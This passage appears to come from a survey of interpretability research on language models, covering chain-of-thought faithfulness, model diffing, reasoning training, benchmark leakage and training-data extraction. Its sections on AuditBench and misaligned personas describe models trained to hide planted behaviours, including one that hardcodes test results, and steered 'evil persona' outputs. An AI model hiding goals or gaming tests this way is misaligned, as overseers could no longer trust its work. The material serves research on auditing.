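Like features, steps in a chain of thought can look like reasoning without contributing to it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem in which the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer didn't change. The second time, it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

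Du and colleagues measured this change for every step in chains from small Qwen3 models, with 50 continuations per step. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps made a clear difference. They then tested whether other models could find those steps by reading the text. The table gives scores for judges they had fine-tuned for the task, where guessing scores about 0.02:

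| Chain ended in | Fine-tuned judges | Best possible, given sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| A correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

Judges without this fine-tuning did much worse. The step that made an answer wrong seems easier to find than the step that made an answer right, perhaps because mistakes are visible in the text.

As the researchers acknowledge, the measure can miss steps that the answer depends on. If a model always calculates the same subtotal correctly, writing it down doesn't change the expected answer, even though the answer depends on it. With thinking mode on, far more chains had a good chance of success from the first step, and the researchers infer that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began writing. The same limitation makes this inference too strong. Each continuation from the first step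 includes nearly the whole chain, so the high success rate could just mean that the model reasons reliably.

Larger models also write reasoning steps that have little effect on their answers. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) covers eleven models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and reports that more than 30% of Kimi K2.6's steps on the MATH benchmark had almost no causal influence on its answer. Removing the least influential half of the steps largely preserved performance.

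**Planting a mistake.** Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong, on school maths (GSM8K), MMLU and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BBH):

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
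| Distilled Qwen 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The kinds of mistake differed between datasets, but difficulty still mattered when Jia and Mu kept the kind the same. Changing numbers misled Gemma 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on hard multi-step arithmetic. The automatic labels probably overstate Gemma's rate on BBH, but in a random sample that people checked, it was still higher (24%) than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%). These results fit the contrast in *Reasoning Theater*. In both cases, the text seems to matter more when the model can't easily get the answer without it.

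The row for the distilled model is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu credit its low error rates to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning on R1's outputs, so it may have learned to check its work by imitating R1. Jia and Mu also changed steps in the solution that comes after the chain of thought. If the chain was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from it.

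### Showing that a model used a written step

In the binary-digits problem, the chain converts the number to 419,430 and then works out that this needs 19 bits. To show that the model used that figure, a researcher would need several results:

1. **The answer isn't settled beforehand.** Just before the figure appears, forced answering and a probe shouldn't already give 19 with high confidence.
2. **Changing the figure changes the answer in the expected way.** If the chain gave 219,430 instead, the model should answer 18. Just any wrong answer wouldn't be enough, because an odd-looking edit can confuse a model. Answering 20 wouldn't count either, because the chain had already considered it.
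3. **Changing only the wording doesn't.** The model should still answer 19 if the sentence gives the same figure in different words.
4. **The content matters, and not just the extra computation.** Replacing the step with filler of the same length should make the model do worse. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites work in which meaningless filler tokens kept much of the benefit of a chain on some tasks.
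5. **The figure doesn't come back.** The researcher has to check that the model doesn't recalculate 419,430 later or copy it from elsewhere in the chain.
6. **Later tokens read it.** Blocking attention to the figure should have much the same effect as removing it. This test needs the weights, and it can also disrupt the model in unrelated ways, so it works best as a check on the others.

Passing these tests would be strong evidence that the figure helped to produce the answer. Failing the second one is harder to interpret. In the real chain, the model later verified 419,430, so it might well correct a planted error and still answer 19, even though it had relied on the figure in the original run.

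## Comparing versions of a model and planting known behaviours

Developers often release a base model alongside the instruct or reasoning model they made from it, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune another version. Researchers call comparing the internals of two such models "model diffing". The method is appealing because the models have most things in common, so there should be less to explain than in either model alone.

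Outsiders who compare two versions of a developer's model don't know what differences they should find. Researchers therefore also plant known behaviours in models and check whether their tools can detect them.

### Averages and crosscoders

The simplest comparison runs both models on the same texts and subtracts one average activation from the other at the same layer:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right)$$

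This works because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a direction usually keeps roughly its old meaning. The result is a single vector that a researcher can read with the logit lens or use for steering. But averaging gives more weight to small, widespread changes than to large, rare ones. If training adds 0.1 along a politeness direction on every text, and 3 along a refusal direction on one text in 100, politeness contributes 0.1 to the average and refusal only 0.03.

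A crosscoder can pick up rare changes because it splits the activations into features first. It is one dictionary trained on two models at once. Each feature has the same strength $f_j$ in both models on a given token, but a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

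If training shrinks a feature's base direction to almost nothing, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this test can be badly misleading. The original crosscoder keeps most features inactive with a penalty on each one:

$$\lambda f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

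The penalty can shrink a direction to zero even when the base model uses it. Suppose $f_j$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and a perfect reconstruction needs a length of 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. Training minimises the squared error plus half the length, which shortens each direction by up to 0.25. The chat direction keeps a length of 1.75, while the base direction drops to zero, so a shared feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

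The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one with only a chat direction and the other with only a base direction. The total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so training does not favour keeping the concept together. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To catch both errors, they take a supposedly exclusive feature, find the amount of it that best fits each model's activations, and divide the base model's amount by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this check.

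Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely fixed the problem, because BatchTopK doesn't penalise length and a split concept takes up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the features that still looked exclusive passed the check, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of harmful request. About 40% were active mainly on the special markers in the chat template, so a researcher who leaves out the template could miss much of what chat training changed.

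Minder and colleagues then added features to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Of the 3,176 features that the BatchTopK crosscoder ranked as most specific to chat, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions early in an answer, and the bottom half closed 6%. Over whole answers, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured. The crosscoder also can't show whether training created a concept or made an existing one active on different text.

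It makes sense to start by comparing the models' outputs, which is simpler than comparing their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model describing differences in behaviour did about as well as a dictionary-based method, and its descriptions were usually more abstract. Internal comparisons are probably more useful for differences that rarely show up in the output.

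### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning models are much better at maths than their base versions. Their training may have taught them new ways to reason, or only when to use ones they already had. To separate these possibilities, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the improvement inside the base model:

1. They trained a tiny dictionary, with 5 to 15 features, on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Each feature stands for a kind of step, such as checking a result.
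2. They trained one steering vector per kind of step for the base model.
3. They had the base model solve problems with the reasoning model running beside it. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, the dictionary picked a kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steered the base model.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, its hybrid 81.8% and a reasoning version 95.8%. The hybrid recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or about 60%. The table averages this share over three maths tests. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models are base Qwen2.5 models trained directly with reinforcement learning.

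| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Distillation | −2% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Distillation | −3% | 15% |
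| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Distillation | 19% | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Distillation | 20% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% | 24% |

The models trained only by reinforcement learning average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for the distilled models, a figure that seems to include QwQ-32B, since the other four average 8%. The three 32-billion-parameter models started from the same base model and reached similar scores, so the size of the gap can't explain why their percentages differ.

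Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. On two of the pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

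But the hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues' claim that steering so few tokens can't pass on the answers seems too strong. In a 500-token solution, steering 6% of the tokens means 30 choices among up to 15 vectors. Those choices could carry up to 117 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The help more likely comes from the timing of the steering, because the reasoning model's predictions may well differ from the base model's just where the base model is about to make a mistake.

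The second half of the conclusion has weaker support. The researchers acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could mean they failed to find the right vectors.

**Backtracking in base Llama.** In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues studied one of the pairs with no recovery, Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version. They ran both models on chains of thought from the distilled model and averaged each model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before the distilled model backtracked, usually around the start of the previous sentence. They then subtracted each model's overall average to get its backtracking direction.

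The direction from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as well as the distilled model's own direction did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and neither made the base model backtrack. The base direction also didn't directly promote words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract, perhaps that a line of argument is going badly, which would help a base model predict text.

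This would reconcile the two studies, because distillation could have taught Llama a new response to a signal it already had. But the direction is only part of the mechanism, since it is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it.

### AuditBench

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a tool should find. They call the altered model a model organism, after the animals biologists study in place of people. The largest set for Llama 3.3 70B is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), with 56 models and 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others depend on the situation, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

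For each of 14 behaviours, the researchers fine-tuned one version of Llama on conversations that showed the behaviour and another on invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to reveal the behaviour, using a milder method for one copy and a stronger method for another, which produced 56 models in total.

An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is fairly generous. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set. These are some of the overall results:

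| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The first three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
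| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. With "automatic prompts", another language model writes many varied inputs and the tool runs them all. Running them automatically mattered a lot, because agents often neglected tools they had to operate themselves. For example, in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder hiding method, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger method. The most useful tools were activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about an activation) and steering with a direction taken from prompts that elicit confessions. The logit lens and Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50 helped little overall. The tools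 didn't include natural language autoencoders, which helped in a separate audit.

Goodfire's dictionary did help with a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, which showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, and 15 times with each of two tools with automatic prompts.

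Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes failed even when a tool gave it useful evidence. One model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The dictionary showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and didn't check for hardcoding. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have. A more capable agent might handle both problems better, so the low scores may be partly due to using Haiku.

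### Misaligned personas

AuditBench's tools examined each model with a planted behaviour without comparing it with the original Llama. Such comparisons have helped researchers study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used dictionaries to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona.

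Arditi and Chen found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and recorded the average activations just before each answer. They then subtracted each original model's average and looked for the dictionary features closest to the difference. These included features for fictional villains, cruelty, sarcasm and psychological manipulation. When they amplified Llama's "evil persona" feature and gave it a prompt offering to grant a wish, its response was a wish for a nuclear meltdown.

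Setting ten of these features to zero in one layer made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them, so the features seem to cause part of the behaviour. However, most of them also became stronger, though less so, when Arditi and Chen fine-tuned the models on good medical advice. Someone who compared only the harmful version with the original would blame the bad advice for changes that harmless fine-tuning also causes.

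In an early comparison on Llama, dictionaries trained on web-style text yielded far fewer misalignment-related features than dictionaries trained on chats did. Neuronpedia hosts Arditi and Chen's main dictionaries for seven layers of each model.

Fine-tuning can also weaken features that keep a model well behaved. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring some of these features can realign a misaligned model. A single direction may still be enough to cause some misbehaviour. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took such a direction from a misaligned Qwen2.5-32B and added it to a model that shared only its pretraining, which produced broad misalignment in only about 2.8% of cases.

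### Why planted behaviours may be too easy to find

The main objection to planted behaviours is that training on one narrow subject leaves unusually obvious traces. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in activations between each model and its original on only the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They then translated this difference into words and used it for steering.

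The results often revealed the planted behaviours, even though the texts had nothing to do with them. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". When the researchers asked a model trained to love cats for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered answer included a cat café.

The researchers gave these results to an agent, GPT-5, and let it send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but not the results. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so a tool that finds planted behaviours easily may fail on behaviours that arise in a developer's normal training.

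The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. Removing the trace made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary web text.

Crosscoders have the opposite difficulty with these models, because the changes are too localised for the usual training to pick up well. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss that favours directions that change between the two models. On ten models with planted behaviours, their version beat ordinary dictionaries but only matched methods that don't use a dictionary.

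**Mixing in other data.** Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible during fine-tuning. With equal amounts of planted and unrelated text, their agent could no longer reliably identify what the planted text was about. But the models, especially a small Llama, also learned the false facts less firmly.

This remedy doesn't always work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed a quirk about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

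To make the training more realistic, Szablewski and colleagues also worked a quirk into the data that Ai2 had used in one stage of training OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. This method requires the developer's training data, so nobody outside Meta or Alibaba can use it with Llama or Qwen.

A cheaper option is to train a clean model on the outputs of one with the quirk. The activation oracles found the quirk 41% of the time in directly trained models and 16% of the time in these student models. The students learn from their teachers' ordinary-looking answers, which may be why they don't pick up the obvious traces. All these models had about a billion parameters, so the method still needs testing on larger ones.

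**Merging back towards the original.** Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. They recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of on example answers alone, then mixing the new weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

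For one model with a bias about age, the planted behaviour was as common at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, but too rare at 0.6 and below. Moving towards the original model also restored most of the medical accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because it changed the style of the model's reasoning. Their models already had almost no readable traces, so adding chat data could help less than it did with Minder's models.

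Wang and colleagues also found that careless training can make a behaviour harder to detect. Among 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Some of a tool's failures to detect planted behaviours may therefore come from damage to the model.

These problems make AuditBench's results harder to generalise. The models trained on equal numbers of relevant and general conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents. That fits the objection about narrow training, but the two kinds of training differ in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to find than any they planted.

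### What two endpoints leave out

Comparing two finished models shows only the combined effect of the training between them. If an instruct model has a flattery direction that its base model lacks, the comparison can't show which training stage added it. The direction may also have been stronger earlier in training, before later stages weakened it.

The same limit applies to the hybrid models. They show that a base model already has many of the steps it needs, but the model could still have learned new steps during reinforcement learning and later lost them. With a planted behaviour, the researcher can save checkpoints during fine-tuning and watch the behaviour appear. But a short run on one model may reveal little about how a similar behaviour develops during a developer's much longer training.

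## Answering questions about training when data and checkpoints are missing

Even close study of a mechanism in a finished model may not reveal how it arose, because different training data can produce the same mechanism. For example, the backtracking direction that Ward, Lin and colleagues found in base Llama 3.1 8B might come from forum posts in which people correct themselves, or from solutions that another model wrote and Meta added to the data.

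Bayes' rule makes the problem more precise. Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible training histories and $E$ what the researcher observes in the weights:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both histories would produce the observation with probability 0.8, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A more detailed study of the direction helps only if it finds something more likely under one history than the other.

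It is hard to tell when a circuit formed without checkpoints, since one that formed in the first week of training can be identical to one that formed in the last. Without the training data, it is also hard to tell whether a model recalled a correct answer or worked it out.

| Question | Can the final weights answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does a direction cause refusals? | Yes | Researchers can change it and look at the output |
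| Can the model recite a given page? | Yes | Researchers can calculate the page's probability |
| Did instruction training strengthen a direction? | Partly | They need the base version, and can't separate the stages in between |
| Was a benchmark in the training data? | Partly | Reciting it is evidence that it was, but failing to recite it is weak evidence that it wasn't |
| What kind of text did the developer fine-tune on? | Partly | Different texts can have much the same effect |
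| When in pretraining did a circuit form? | No | This takes checkpoints |
| Which documents taught the model a behaviour? | No | This takes the data, and usually retraining without those documents |

### Qwen2.5 and random rewards

Reinforcement learning for maths normally gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with much worse rewards, and its score on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) still rose a lot:

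| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing from the coin flips and wrong answers, and some got worse.

The coin-flip result is especially odd. The training algorithm, GRPO, favours answers with above-average rewards, so when rewards are random, the pushes towards and away from any kind of answer should cancel out on average.

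In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can't go above 0.6, but the limit for a token at 0.85 would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never restricts increases for likely tokens, and the model becomes more likely to write whatever it already tended to write.

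Qwen2.5-Math tends to write Python code in its reasoning, without running it. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without, and that training raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. If those two accuracies stayed the same, the increase in code can't fully explain the gain from training with coin-flip rewards, because even a rise to 100% would have added only 0.35 × 32.9, or about 11.5 points, roughly half of that gain.

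### Testing for leaked questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions before. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often each model wrote the rest word for word.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
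| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests came out after Qwen2.5's release in September 2024.

If a model can complete a maths question word for word from its opening, that is evidence that the question was in its training data, because being good at maths helps a model solve a problem but hardly helps it predict the wording. In one example, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the original question exactly, including the perfect powers and the number 2²⁴. If a model completes 50% of the questions that were in its training data and 1% of those that weren't, one completion multiplies the odds of a leak by 50.

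The comparisons also count against two other explanations for Qwen's completions. If MATH-500 questions were just predictable, Llama should have completed more of them, and if Qwen were just good at guessing, it should have completed some of the new ones. So it is safe to conclude that many MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data, even though no outsider has seen that data.

The test doesn't show how the questions got into the training data, how many copies there were or at what stage of training they appeared. It also doesn't show that Qwen memorised the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened questions, but it could have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it.

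### What caused the gains

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also argued that the leak explains why random rewards worked. They generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random ones produced no reliable gain. But these long decimal calculations differ from competition maths in more ways than being new, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the leak.

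Some of the gain may not be real. Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the question is in the official chat template, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about claims of better reasoning, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, which requires no training.

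In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the leak is not the cause. They tested whether models could complete questions from KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and found no sign of leakage. Training with random rewards still improved scores in some of its categories. The table shows scores before and after this training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
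|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 → 57.5 | 32.5 → 26.8 |
| KOR-Bench, operations | 27.2 → 53.6 | 60.4 → 69.2 |
| KOR-Bench, counterfactuals | 17.2 → 30.8 | 86.4 → 87.2 |
| BBH, multi-step reasoning | 45.2 → 32.7 | 38.6 → 32.1 |

They conclude that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, which they measure by whether at least one of several attempts is correct. The choice of measure matters because Qwen's ordinary score was higher on BBH, where it got worse, than on either KOR-Bench category. Part of the gain on operations may also come from learning the answer format, since rewarding only the format raised Qwen's score there by 10 points.

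Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They also dispute the role of clipping, which they say makes a model more certain of its answers without giving it a useful signal. In their account, a stronger model does better because it writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with bad rewards. They copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of memorised answers. Scaling certain MLP neurons in this part of the model raised or lowered performance on the leaked benchmarks. Llama showed no comparable pattern.

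The way they chose the questions is the weak point. They treated a question as leaked if Qwen got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the same would be true of a question Qwen had newly learned to solve. MinervaMath, one of their two main benchmarks, also shows hardly any leakage in the completion test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of only 1 of its 272 questions. The neurons seem to matter for the gains, but they may do something other than recall.

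In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) could run a cleaner experiment because their model, OLMo 2 7B, has public checkpoints. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same written answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated problems. Each result is an average of 16 runs.

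| Who wrote the answers | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| The later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Leaked questions can't explain gains on new problems. Differences in the rewarded answers can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more, so something about the model itself must matter. But because mid-training may have included many similar problems, the experiment rules out only recall of particular questions, not familiarity with the type.

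The averages are a better guide than the best runs that Mao and colleagues emphasise. In one run the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points.

The evidence for the leak is strong, but random rewards can help even without a leak. It is still unknown how much of Qwen's 21.4-point gain came from the leak. Finding out would require a version of Qwen trained without the questions, which only Alibaba could make.

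The leak also affects other research that uses these models. Venhoff and colleagues steered base Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500 and took its higher score as a sign that it could already reason. If the questions were also in the 32-billion-parameter model's training data, steering may have raised the score partly by helping it recall them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards, cites a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance for bad rewards could be familiarity with the test. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of leakage in the newer Qwen3-8B.

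### Extracting text from a model

Someone with the weights can calculate the probability that a model continues a passage word for word by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole continuation has a probability of about 8%. At 0.5 per token, it would be about one in a million billion. Even a probability of a few per cent is therefore hard to explain unless the model was trained on the text.

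Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested passages throughout many books for memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised large parts of some, including popular ones still in copyright. For some books, the Llama 3 models had memorised about ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimate. Most measurements concern short passages, but the researchers also reconstructed a heavily memorised book from a single opening prompt.

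A successful extraction shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the developer had a copy of the book, because text from popular books appears in quotations, reviews and pirated copies all over the web. A failed extraction shows only that the model doesn't readily reproduce the passage. The model may have been trained on the passage once and retained only the gist, or it may reproduce it with a different prompt.

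**Recovering fine-tuning examples.** Chat templates offer another way to recover fine-tuning examples, because a model usually sees these templates only in later training. *Magpie* (2024) used this to generate training data with Llama 3 Instruct. It gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model made up a user's question.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked how close such text comes to the real training examples. They generated a million samples with OLMo 2 13B and compared each with the 939,000 examples from the model's instruction training, using an embedding model to score similarity in meaning. In one pair, two versions of a maths question differed only in the wrong answer options and minor formatting. Their embedding score was 0.986, but their character-matching score was 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9.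 The researchers estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the memorised examples.

When OLMo 2 7B was trained on about 930,000 of the extracted examples, it scored roughly as well on most benchmarks as when it was trained on the originals, but its score for following instructions fell from 66% to 50%. The method also worked on a model trained by reinforcement learning, which sometimes reproduced its training questions word for word.

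Barbero and colleagues could check all this only because the training data for both models is public. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct also writes text that looks like training examples, but outsiders have no training data to compare it with. High similarity scores aren't enough on their own. Samples from OLMo 2 had an average best match of 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 without it, which means much of the similarity doesn't come from the template.

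If a researcher sampled a million conversations from Llama and found none with flattery, this would suggest that flattering examples aren't among those Llama reproduces most easily. They could still be in the training data, because OLMo 2 reproduced some examples far more readily than others.

### Inferring data from a change in weights

With the base version as well, a researcher can ask which texts would have moved the weights in the direction they actually moved. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start from a score that amounts to

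$$s(x) = -\nabla \ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$ are the original and fine-tuned weights and $-\nabla \ell(x;\theta_0)$ is the direction in which training on text $x$ would first push the model. A high score means that this push points the same way as the overall change. Picking the top scores gives a thousand near-copies of the same text, so the method builds up a set whose combined push fits best.

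In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 to sort news stories into four topics. The method then selected 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which had been in the fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. A new model trained on these texts was 80% accurate, compared with 66% when trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% when trained on the real data.

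The chosen passages were barely more like the real news stories than random ones were. Their distance from the real stories was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In a separate check, replacing all the chosen texts with real ones gave a distance of about 0.69. The method found data that works for training, but it didn't recover the data the model had learned from. This is a small example of the original problem, since encyclopedia passages and news stories led to fairly similar models.

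If the method fails, that doesn't show that the developer didn't use a certain kind of text, because the public collection may have contained nothing suitable or the search may have missed it. The tests used only 10,000 short texts for each fine-tuned model. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens and starts from random weights that developers rarely publish, so the method probably wouldn't work for it.

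### Substitutes for the missing data

Researchers can also study something else in place of the developer's data or model.

| Substitute | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search a public text collection | The model probably saw similar text | The developer's private data may still contain it |
| Train a model further on suspected data | That kind of data can cause the behaviour | The amount, the order or the starting model may have been wrong |
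| Repeat the finding in another family | It doesn't depend on one developer's choices | Data, size, architecture or later training could be the reason |
| Repeat it on Olmo 3 | Researchers can trace it to documents and checkpoints | Olmo 3 may be too small or lack the relevant data |

A public collection is most useful for common material. Many web pages explain how to add fractions, so Qwen was almost certainly trained on some of them. The collection is less useful for studying a developer's own additions, such as the synthetic problems or paid ratings that may matter most for a reasoning model.

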